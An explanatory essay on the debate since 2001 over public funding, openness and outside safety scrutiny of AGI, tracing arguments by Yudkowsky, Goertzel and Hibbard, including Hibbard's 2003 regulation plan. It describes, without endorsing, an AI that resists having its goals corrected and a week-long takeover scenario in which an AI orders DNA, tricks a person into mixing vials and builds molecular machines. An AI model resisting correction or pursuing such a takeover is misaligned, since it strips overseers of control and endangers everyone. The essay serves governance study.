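# Whether AGI development should be publicly funded and open to outside safety scrutiny

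## What public funding, openness and outside scrutiny mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since about 2001, people who expect it to be built have disagreed over who should fund it, how much of their work the developers should publish, and whether outsiders should be able to inspect or halt a project. The dispute began on mailing lists, among people with very little money to spend, and has since reached governments and some of the world's largest companies.

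### AGI, Friendly AI and hard takeoff

The name AGI came out of a search for a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a collection with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase in 1997. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be wholly general, so generality is a matter of degree, which makes rules about AGI hard to write. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, mention a workshop at which a dozen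 specialists tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed to act, and to keep acting, for human benefit. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term to describe behaviour and left the mechanism open. Once an AI can make real-world plans, its actions should help people and not harm them. The difficulty is ensuring that they continue to do so. A shorter article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), gives the example of an AI whose fixed, final goal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist the change, because a future self that paints cars red would paint fewer green ones. Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that treats its goals as guesses about what its programmers meant, and so has a reason to accept correction. Builders would have to put this in early,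 before the AI could resist. An examiner checking for it would therefore have to look at how the goals work inside the machine, since good behaviour under ordinary conditions would reveal much less.

A hard takeoff is an AI's rapid rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability through self-improvement. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one. The AI can also add hardware and exploit the speed of transistors, which switch far faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky writes in his glossary that the whole rise takes "days or hours". In a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades.

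The difference directly affects inspection. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an exchange in which Goertzel said that government regulation and careful peer review become relevant if true AI arrives gradually, but that a hard takeoff offers no such safeguards. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the runaway stage to follow years or decades after them. Yudkowsky's side thought true AI possible within ten years, and admitted that this was not a cautious estimate. Much of the early disagreement about regulators was about these timescales, because outside reviewers need time to act.

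### Who was arguing, and where

The argument began on SL4, an email list that Yudkowsky started as an offshoot of the Extropians, an older list for enthusiasts of future technology. The initials stand for "Shock Level Four", his label for the ideas most people find hardest to think about clearly. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. The list was moderated, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced subjects over the basics. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, one participant recalls that AGI was the biggest topic, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous. The participant was writing some twenty years later and admits to gaps, but this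 account of Yudkowsky's position matches what he was publishing at the time.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity funded by donations and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was founded to speed up the development of AI. By June 2001 it was publishing his nearly book-length work on how to make AI safe, which opened with a line of praise from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind.

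Yudkowsky and Goertzel were on good terms but already disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In an October 2000 message, *`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel pictured an AI growing smarter slowly, inside an economy still run by humans. Yudkowsky hoped to change his mind, or at least to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case. Engineers use the same argument to justify building a bridge for a load it may never carry. It can persuade someone who thinks a hard takeoff unlikely, provided the extra precautions take little effort. *What is Friendly AI?* claimed that the effort of making an AI Friendly looked small compared with the effort of making an AI at all.

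Hibbard brought government into the discussion on 9 May 2003 with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which accused the institute of ignoring the political process. Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, which he sent to the SL4 mailing list and a second list devoted to AGI. Speed remained in dispute for years. The economist Robin Hanson later argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts, which MIRI collected as a book by the two of them.

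Academic meetings came later. Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had asked the futurist Bruce Klein to help him find money for AGI research. Klein failed to persuade investors and decided that the subject needed a better reputation first, so the two organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Admission was free, and they, mostly Klein, covered the costs from their own limited savings. Goertzel found that many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them for fear of what colleagues would think. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became an annual event. So for most of this period, people were debating federal regulation of a field whose leading organisers were paying for meetings themselves.

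### Kinds of public money

Public funding is government money for development, and it may or may not bring ownership or control.

Under a grant, a government pays a university, company or charity to do specified work. The recipient usually keeps what it makes and chooses its own staff. The government can attach conditions, but its main leverage is deciding whether to renew the grant. In a state laboratory, the government is closer to an employer. It sets the programme, owns the machines and can end a line of work by internal order.

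An equity stake makes the government a shareholder, whose returns and influence depend on the size of the stake and the votes attached to its shares. A government with a tenth of the votes earns a return if the company prospers and can speak at the annual meeting, but other shareholders can outvote it. A government that owns the whole company can appoint the board, change the company's aims or close it.

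A government that funds an AGI developer through a grant owns no part of it. If the government instead buys existing shares from a private investor, it becomes a part owner, but the money goes to the investor and not to the developer. An argument for public funding therefore does not by itself support public control. Anyone who wants both has to explain which form of funding would give the government control, and how.

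### What outsiders can see

Openness is how much of a project outsiders can see or use. Nobody is simply open or closed, since, as Nick Bostrom puts it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), openness is a "vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. Seven of them matter here:

- code, meaning the programs that build and run the system;
- weights, the numbers that a system acquires in training and needs in order to work (a model whose weights anyone can download and run is an open-weight model);
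- research, such as algorithms and experimental findings;
- data, the material from which the system learns;
- safety methods, the techniques for controlling a system and for finding out whether the control works;
- capabilities, or what the system can do now and what its makers expect it to do next;
- plans, including the project's goals and who inside it makes decisions.

A project can be open about one of these and closed about another. Yudkowsky's 2001 book describes a "flight recorder" that logs everything that goes into an AI: sensory data and keystrokes with their exact timing, every change to the source code, and the hardware configuration. The recorder writes to memory that can't be changed afterward, so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past instant. For poorer projects, he suggested a cheaper version, with a separate subsystem that writes out the AI's train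 of thought in readable form and makes daily or weekly backups. A company could publish a complete recorder design for its rivals to build without revealing any of its own AI's code.

Some safety methods are harder to separate from the rest of the research. Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI treat its goals as guesses is part of the AI's architecture, and a description detailed enough to copy would reveal part of how the system works. A developer that promises to publish "all safety work" would therefore have to publish some of its other research too, or make exceptions.

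### What outsiders can do

Outside scrutiny means that people the project does not control examine its safety. The lightest form is reading what the developer has published. Hibbard did this for his 2003 critique, working from three documents on the institute's website and looking for mistakes in the reasoning. A reader can find a bad argument this way but cannot discover what the developer left out.

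Testing a finished model gives outsiders their own evidence about how it behaves. They set it tasks, try to provoke it into doing harm and record what happens. The results cover only the situations they thought to try, and come after the developer has built the model. If the danger arises during development, as it would in a hard takeoff, this testing comes too late.

Inspectors who examine work in progress can catch a problem sooner. They need access to code, experiments, logs and staff, and enough skill to make sense of them. One standard objection is that officials would never understand the designs. Hibbard answered that designers should have to satisfy regulators that a design is safe, as makers of other dangerous technologies do. This works if designers are merely unwilling to explain a system, but it is less convincing if they can't explain it because nobody yet understands why it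 behaves as it does.

A veto is the right to forbid a project to start, continue or release its product. Someone can hold this power without knowing much about the project, as may be true of a minister with authority to close a laboratory. An inspector who works in the laboratory may know more but only be able to write a critical report.

### Four arrangements

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was publicly funded but was neither open nor subject to outside scrutiny. The government ran it in secret, and only people within that government could have stopped it.

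Volunteers can develop software in public without state support, as many programmers did with the operating system Linux. Goertzel and Pitt use Linux as the model for an open approach to AGI, which they followed in their own project, OpenCog. Anyone may read, criticise and copy its code.

A private company can keep its secrets and still be inspected. American firms that operate nuclear reactors raise private capital and protect their commercial information, but federal inspectors work at their plants and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. Hibbard, with nuclear power in mind, predicted that the public would not let AI go unregulated once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence.

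Finally, a state laboratory can publish everything it finds. The Human Genome Project came close to this. Government laboratories and publicly funded university centres put new DNA sequences into open databases within about a day of producing them. Biologists everywhere could use the results, but this access gave them no right to halt the sequencing.

A project's position on one of the three choices does not determine its position on the other two, though some combinations are hard to sustain. Publishing the code weakens every veto, because a regulator who closes the original project cannot recall the copies. Goertzel and Pitt, who lean towards openness, acknowledge that terrorists might take an open AGI project and develop their own version of it. If a government owns the developer, a government inspector is no longer an outsider, so independent scrutiny has to come from somewhere the executive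 does not control, such as a court, a legislature or another country.

Most proposals can be classified by who pays and what they get for the money, who can see the work and which parts of it, and who can stop it and at what stage. In 2001, private donors funded the Singularity Institute, anyone could read its safety theory, and nobody outside the institute could stop its work.

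## The Singularity Institute's case against regulators and review boards, 2001 to 2008

The Singularity Institute did not want regulators to oversee AI research, whether its own or anyone else's. Yudkowsky gave the reasons in the policy chapter that closes *Creating Friendly AI*. He marked regulation and relinquishment (never developing a technology) with a minus, and marked "selective support", which means helping the technology or project you prefer, with a plus.

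His case against regulation rests on four claims:

- The ablest researchers will run the most advanced AI projects, and they are also the likeliest to make AI safe.
- A review board can help only if at least one leading project is less competent than the board, and it may do harm by imposing its ideas on the others.
- No law can be both checkable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.
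- The rules that a government could enforce in practice would be misguided ones.

If all of this is true, outsiders should leave the leading projects alone and help the one they trust most.

Yudkowsky also wanted people to compare dangers, and he thought most people did this badly. Suppose one policy has a 95 per cent chance of carrying a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a supposed 5 per cent chance of avoiding the danger altogether. Another policy always carries a 20 per cent risk. The first policy ends in catastrophe about 86 per cent of the time, but Yudkowsky feared that people would still prefer it because only it offers any hope of complete safety.

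### Computing power

Yudkowsky pictured a line showing how intelligent researchers need to be to build AI. In 2001 the line was far above human ability, but it sank as computers became faster. He imagined a row of peaks below it, one for each of the best AI projects. The project whose peak the line touched first would be the first to succeed.

This is why he expected the most capable researchers to lead. When AI is only just possible, only they can build it. He also thought that building an AI on the computers of 2001 took more genius than making it Friendly, so a team that could build one could presumably make it Friendly too.

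More computing power weakens this protection. It makes AI easier to build, but making an AI Friendly depends on architecture and understanding, and faster chips don't obviously help with either. Eventually a team will be able to build an AI without being able to make it safe. Later, any good hacker might be able to build one. Yudkowsky thought someone might even create an AI by accident on a single machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or on a network a million times as powerful. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first becomes feasible, because waiting would only bring in less able builders.

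Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory with time and experience, so a pause in building AI could be useful if safety research continued. But he did not think such a pause was possible. A government might restrict AI projects, but chips would keep improving, and the advantage would pass to countries or groups that ignored the restrictions and cared less about safety.

The number of competing projects matters too. Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of the system. A careful project would then lose little time to a careless one, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. But with a great excess of computing power, programmers could breed AIs by trial and error, keeping the variants that worked best. Building the AI would then be quick, and making it Friendly would take most of the effort, so a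 project that skipped that step would win. He wrote that under those conditions humanity might survive ten first-rank projects but not a hundred.

He gave no calculation, but suppose each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of being careful. The chance that all of them are careful is then about 60 per cent with ten projects and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

### The review board

Some people had proposed a review board of eminent scientists. Yudkowsky conceded that even a board that understood Friendly AI no better than the average researcher could do some good, as long as it understood more than the worst of the leading projects and could correct them. But he asked how much "chaos" the board would cause by enforcing its ideas on everyone else.

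Nearly every AI safety proposal Yudkowsky had heard was about restraining AIs, usually with a rule that the machine could never break or remove, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. His own design needed an AI that could examine its goals and correct mistakes in them. He thought a reviewer who focused on restraint would see this ability as a loophole and order the programmers to close it, which would make the best project more dangerous. He didn't want a board to enforce his own theory either, because he thought people would use political influence to defend any official theory, and it would stop improving.

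The argument is strongest when there are few leading projects and all of them are good. It is weaker in the situation Yudkowsky feared most, when there are many projects. A hundred projects would almost certainly include a careless one for a board to correct, and in a hard takeoff one careless project may be enough to cause a catastrophe. By his own test, then, the case for a board gets stronger as the number of projects grows.

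Yudkowsky also treated safety failures as failures of understanding. In a 2003 reply to Hibbard, he wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is people doing it by accident. But competent people can also take risks because a rival is close behind or their investors are impatient. An outside reviewer who knows less but has nothing to gain from an early launch may still catch something they preferred to overlook.

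A board could also leave the design to the project and require the project to prove its case, as Hibbard wanted regulators to do. This would avoid most of the harm of imposing a bad theory, but a board that wrongly refused a careful project would still delay it while others carried on.

Review boards also have more practical problems, which even a very competent board would face. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a paper on how to model the risk, lists boards as a possible safeguard but notes that they would have to judge research correctly, which could be hard. A board might have no authority over work in other countries without a treaty, and it could miss secret projects entirely.

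The idea survived Yudkowsky's criticism. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, reports that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards for AGI research in 2012, modelled on those that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. By 2023, many specialists supported some kind of outside checking. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, 50 of 51 respondents agreed that AGI laboratories should have third-party audits of their models, and 43 agreed strongly. However, audits are a milder measure than a board with power over designs, and the respondents' agreement doesn't show that auditors would find the dangerous flaws.

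### What a court could check

Yudkowsky compared AI with nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms and molecules. The Foresight Institute had recommended in its published safety guidelines for nanotechnology that a self-copying device carry its blueprint in encrypted form. A copying error would then scramble the whole blueprint, making a working mutant unlikely. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a device's blueprint is encrypted.

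Friendly AI had fewer features of that kind. An inspector might be able to confirm, with some effort, that a design included certain parts. But Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's safety depended on whether its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained its goals to it, and he could not see how anyone would verify that. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that can be changed separately. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this without a law, while others will write code that looks modular but probably isn't.

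Lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle to effective regulation than politics. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher following them already understood enough to have written them. If the leading theorist of Friendly AI couldn't write such rules for willing colleagues, a legislature had little chance of writing rules that would work on researchers who resisted them.

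This is a good argument against a law that guarantees safety, but few laws guarantee anything. Building codes are worth having if they reduce the number of collapses, even if they don't prevent them all. Yudkowsky had said that people should compare risks and stop looking for complete safety, yet here he held the law to that standard. His later challenge to advocates of regulation, which Hibbard quotes in a message of 29 May 2003, was fairer. He asked for one enforceable regulation that would "improve the chances" of a good outcome.

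*Creating Friendly AI* describes Yudkowsky's "flight recorder", a log that a government could require every advanced project to keep. An inspector could check that the recorder existed and worked. It would not make the AI Friendly, but it would help investigators find out what had gone wrong in a project that failed without destroying everything. It might be useless in a hard takeoff.

So the claim that enforceable rules would be misguided is a prediction about politics. Yudkowsky based it on the proposals he had heard, most of which were about restraining machines. Those proposals fairly represented opinion in 2001, when hardly anyone had worked on the subject, but they are weaker evidence of what legislators would propose after two decades of research.

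He preferred informal pressure from people free to judge for themselves how well a project was doing. Lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help them, as long as nobody relied on these alone. It is hard to embarrass a company that keeps its designs and test results secret, so this pressure works only if outsiders can see a good deal of the project.

### Selective support

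Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was a well-known advocate of relinquishment. He argued in 2000 that "we" must give up certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity has no "we" that can make such decisions, and that anyone who thought otherwise should first try getting the whole planet to relinquish nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

Selective support doesn't need that kind of unity, because each new supporter of a project can add some good straight away, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes to pass one. In practice the institute had started its own Friendly AI project, tried to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas, circulated its theory as widely as it could and asked for donations.

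Yudkowsky thought that public approval of AI could help nonprofit projects catch up with commercial ones, since philanthropic funding depends more on public opinion. This would be an advantage, in his view, only if the nonprofits gave more attention to safety. Public disapproval worried him more. He expected a technophobic panic that would slow AI research without slowing the growth of computing power, discredit work on Friendly AI along with other AI research, and lead politicians to adopt unworkable policies. He also thought public misinformation was likely to peak at the worst possible time.

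The comparison covers philanthropic and commercial money but leaves out government grants. Selective support could also be paid for by taxpayers. For example, according to LessWrong, McGinnis argued in 2010 that government should not try to regulate AGI, partly because countries might race each other, but should fund research meant to produce safe AGI.

Donors and grant-makers have to judge which design is safe, the same difficulty Yudkowsky had raised against regulators. A donor who can't tell a sound theory of Friendliness from an unsound one is no better placed than a review board. Selective support has the advantage that a mistaken donor backs only one bad project, while a mistaken regulator can spoil all of them at once. That matters if AI develops slowly and the bad project can fail harmlessly, but much less if the first AI to take off determines the outcome, because that AI may come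 from the bad project.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky returned to these questions in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He announced it to his readers as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked them to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the chapter. In it, he says much less about review boards and asks how many people have to cooperate for a plan to work.

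A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people defect. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most of a large group, such as the voters in a country or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies unworkable and majoritarian ones possible but slow, since they require building a political movement over decades. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through global political change.

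The same scheme applies to technology policy. A small group can speed up a good technology, but slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority. Stopping one altogether tends to require everybody, and in 2008 he dismissed the idea for that reason, although he later came to support an international ban.

Yudkowsky described a world in which legislation would be useful, where the first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones. Researchers could then learn from each other's successes, and a law might require them to report their safety strategies publicly or penalise them if their AIs cause damage. Such laws would not prevent every mistake, but most AIs would be Friendly, and that might be enough. Both laws are enforceable and neither is based on Asimov's laws of robotics, so by 2008 Yudkowsky could think of sensible regulations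 himself. His remaining objection was that we probably don't live in that world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. One of his scenarios takes about a week. An AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order, and gets someone, through payment or trickery, to mix the vials that come back. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it can rearrange matter faster than people can respond. A hostile AI would then wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one could prevent a hostile one from ever appearing. On this view, someone has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard, and a parliament could not act within a week.

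Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case, but admitted that this was an opinion with no precise calculation behind it. A 2008 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *global catastrophic risks*, found some of his claims about the speed of a takeover implausible. The reviewer thought the argument survived because it needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. That seems right about who ends up with the power, but the case against legislation does depend on speed. If the leader needs ten years to turn an early advantage into a decisive one, governments have that long to inspect it, restrain it or take it over.

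The 2008 chapter also contains evidence against the 2001 claim that the most capable researchers are the most likely to handle safety. Yudkowsky cited the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon hoped to make significant progress in one summer on problems that included self-improving machines, and they didn't mention safety even to dismiss it. Yudkowsky wrote that half a century later, AI researchers still did not see Friendly AI as part of their problem. He found one exception in a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He also complained that the field's most powerful methods, such as neural networks, were too opaque for the kind of safety he had in mind.

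He could reply that none of these people were close to building AGI, and that anyone who got close would have to understand much more. But nobody can test that claim until it is nearly too late to act on the result. The evidence doesn't clearly favour regulators either, since a review board in 2007 would have drawn its members from the same field.

### Talent or money

The arguments so far assume that the best researchers lead. Hibbard challenged this assumption in 2003, predicting that wealthy organisations would own the computers running the most powerful AIs, whoever had the ideas. The large language models of the 2020s provide a partial test of his prediction.

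Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from the computing power used to train it, and how much came from improvements shared across the field, advantages peculiar to one company, and a remainder specific to the individual model. Computing power explained about a third of the differences in score across all the models, but 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier.

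The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the best one at the start. Shared technical progress over the same period was worth a factor of about 7.5. Some companies had their own methods that got up to 61 times as much out of each unit of computing as small developers managed, but these advantages showed mainly in smaller and cheaper models.

Computing power on this scale is expensive, so the result supports Hibbard. It doesn't show that talent is unimportant, because the study compares companies that already use broadly the same methods and doesn't measure the ability of the people who invented them. Talented founders also attract investors, and rich companies hire talented researchers, so the most talented people may still end up in the leading projects. But they will be employees, and the owners will decide how much time to spend on safety.

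The study also supports Yudkowsky's picture of the sinking line. The computing power needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers during the period, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when smaller developers are included. Better methods caused the drop, whereas he had mostly expected cheaper hardware to cause it, but the effect is the one he feared. A few rich companies lead, and many others can soon afford what the leaders had a year or two earlier.

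In 2001, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that differences in funding mattered much more than differences in intelligence. If so, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. In that case, a charity with a few donors could not expect to build the first AGI, and even a hundred million dollars might not be enough. The charity could still work out the theory and publish it, but every company rich enough to lead would have to adopt it, including those whose owners saw no profit in doing so. Persuading all of them is much closer to the political work he had hoped to avoid.

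## Bill Hibbard's 2003 plan for a government AGI project, and Yudkowsky's reply

Hibbard thought this political work was unavoidable, and he spent three weeks of May 2003 arguing for it on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists. He first complained about the institute's theory. By the end of the month he had drafted a law, a plan for a government AGI project to go with it, and a scheme for policing computer chips.

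### Who sets an AI's values

Hibbard pictured advanced AI as a reinforcement learner, a machine that tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that bring a reward. Whoever defines the reward sets the machine's values. In his opening message of 9 May, he predicted that the organisation paying for the machine would define the reward, whatever its researchers wanted. A corporation's AI would pursue profit, and a government's would pursue political and military power.

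Hibbard thought well-meaning researchers could not prevent this. They would make the breakthroughs, but rich organisations would get their ideas by reading their work, buying it or hiring them. A government might also seize the research and forbid the researchers to publish, as the United States had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, and the most dangerous to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Hibbard (2005) explained in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that this was because a person can know only about 200 others well, while a machine that knew everybody and understood how they affect one another could predict and manipulate a country's economy and politics.

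Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement acting through elected government could make such organisations build AIs that protected everyone. The government would need an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules, much as it already regulated makers of cars and household chemicals.

Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing to fight over, and that people competing to control an AI were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". They compete, he argued, because they believe that an AI simply does what it is told. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that were fair to the whole species. Someone who knew less would build an AI that did something they had not intended, and if it were powerful enough, it would kill them and everyone else.

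This argument works only if skill and goodwill go together. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he offered no evidence beyond his sense of what such a person would be like. Hibbard's point about employment matters because the person who understands an AI may not be the one who decides what it is for. Yudkowsky answered only that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, which may have been true of him but did not address the problem at other laboratories.

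### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a different view of AI. He listed six assumptions behind that view and rejected all of them. Hibbard responded to the list on 11 May and denied that he had made several of the assumptions.

Yudkowsky's list began with the idea that AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. Hibbard objected mainly to "short-term", because intelligence includes foreseeing the long-term effects of one's actions. In 2026 the description is partly right. Companies sell AI as a tool, and a model usually does roughly what its user asks. But developers also let models work for hours with little supervision, and the models sometimes finish a task in ways nobody approved.

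The next assumption was that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and that everyone has much the same theory to work with. Hibbard accepted most of this, but added that better algorithms matter too, and that important ones had never stayed secret from powerful organisations for long. Hibbard's view has held up well. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found that computing power explained most of the differences between models at the frontier, and no small team has taken the lead through a radical insight on cheap hardware. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power people could "brute-force" an AI they did not understand. He deserves some credit too, since this fairly describes how companies came to build large language models.

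The third item was that there would be no self-improving "seed" AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and that new forces would instead enter society gradually as everyone's technology advanced at about the same rate. Hibbard disowned this assumption, asking "Where did this come from?" He did expect runaway growth eventually. The assumption nevertheless describes the 2020s quite well, since several companies have released models of similar ability within months of each other. That may change, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, which is how Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to begin.

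Yudkowsky also accused Hibbard of treating AI morality as an easy problem, with solutions that people could specify completely and then rely on. Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy, though he did think its starting values could be simple. He gave the example of a baby, who loves its mother because of warmth, milk and smiles, and whose love grows much richer as the child learns about the world. He thought an AI that began with simple measures of human happiness would develop in the same way. Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty. Companies today train models on examples and on people's ratings of their answers, and the models usually behave acceptably, but nobody can write down a model's values in full or guarantee them.

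Yudkowsky was also right about officials, at least literally. He said Hibbard assumed that government workers could look at a design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe. In 2026 neither officials nor engineers can read a large model's values from its weights, so they mostly test how it behaves. This undermines Hibbard's plan, which required designers to prove to the regulator that their designs were safe. If nobody can produce such a proof, an honest regulator will never grant a licence, and licensing becomes the prohibition that Hibbard thought impossible. Hibbard's own example suggests this could happen, since he noted that Americans had stopped building new nuclear power plants because of doubts about safety.

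The last assumption was that there is something worth voting on. For Yudkowsky, this meant that some features of an AI must make a difference to society, officials must understand them, and the public's interest in them must conflict with the developer's. Regulation is then worth having only if society loses more when a developer settles these features in its own favour than when less competent people overrule the developer. Hibbard replied that an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a great many people.

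Hibbard was right about present systems. Voters can understand the question of whether a chatbot should try to keep a lonely teenager talking or help an army choose targets, and companies can profit from getting the answer wrong. Yudkowsky conceded that he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics if an AI could not rapidly improve itself, but he was worried about AI that could.

### Takeoff speed and the case for regulating

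The thread had split in many directions by 23 May, when Goertzel suggested that the main difference was between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one. Hibbard started from this distinction in a long message on 26 May. He wrote that if the singularity comes too fast for the public to react, nobody needs to worry about regulation, because it will be too late. If there is time, people will react anyway, since films and novels have prepared them to fear intelligent machines.

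Hibbard considered whether to ban AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He thought a ban was technically impossible because it would mean halting technological progress worldwide. He thought unregulated AI was politically impossible and almost certainly unsafe. But he did not want regulation immediately, because he thought it would be counterproductive in 2003, when there were many experiments but nothing close to real intelligence.

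Hibbard then answered a list of objections. One was that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an outlaw finish first. He replied that outlaws would be slowed more, because they would have to hide large computers, clever designers and heavy network use. He added that the law-abiding side could have far more money. He put the American economy at about $10 trillion a year, the federal budget at $2.3 trillion and defence at $0.4 trillion, and said he could easily imagine a federal project for safe AI on the scale of these figures.

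Hibbard called countries that refused to regulate AI "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that their greater wealth would help them build safe AI first. In 2026, neither political trend looks dependable, and some of the strongest AI developers are in China.

Hibbard also responded to the common objection that officials would never understand the designs. He said that government employees had worked on the Manhattan Project and were finding cures for diseases.

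All of these answers depended on an estimate of how likely AI was to be safe without regulation. Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. If that is correct, even a clumsy law is likely to help, because there is little to lose. Yudkowsky thought a capable project had a real chance if left alone, and a clumsy law could ruin that chance. Goertzel's distinction doesn't account for this part of the disagreement, because two people who both expected a slow takeoff could still differ over whether the leading developers would behave well without being forced to.

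### One enforceable regulation

The same day, Yudkowsky set a challenge that he said no proponent of AI regulation had yet met. He asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said he had often heard people call for "regulation" but never for a particular one.

Hibbard answered on 29 May, after warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. His rule covered any artifact that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and implements "learning", meaning that its responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and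 this program would supply the happiness value.

He guessed that *N* should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. He wanted it high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to cover machines significantly more intelligent than people. "Mundane" learning programs that needed more computing power could get individual exemptions. Inspections would verify how their owners used them, and courts would settle disputes.

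Hibbard described two ways of enforcing the rule. In the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above the limit, in something like the Manhattan Project. Private companies could take part as contractors, and several designs could compete inside the project, as the "Fat Man" and "Little Boy" bombs had. The project's huge resources would also draw talented designers away from outlaw projects. In the less strict version, the government would run its own project and also license private ones. Inspectors would work inside the private design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the work complied. In both versions, reviewers would check every design. The national academies of engineering and science, private bodies that advise the American government, would oversee the reviewers.

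Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects by watching chips and people. Computing chips are used everywhere but made in relatively few factories, so manufacturers could build a device into every chip above a certain power to detect its use in a large cluster working on a single tightly connected problem. The chip would then stop working unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Hibbard took the idea from a proposal, which he opposed, to build copyright protection into chips. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and supply them only to inspected computing centres. Police could also recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people, and people take bribes and fall out with each other. Abroad, treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear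 facilities, would coordinate inspection.

This meets most of Yudkowsky's challenge. A court could decide whether a company had a certificate for its cluster, and an inspector could count the chips. Whether the rule would have improved anyone's chances depends on the happiness clause and the number.

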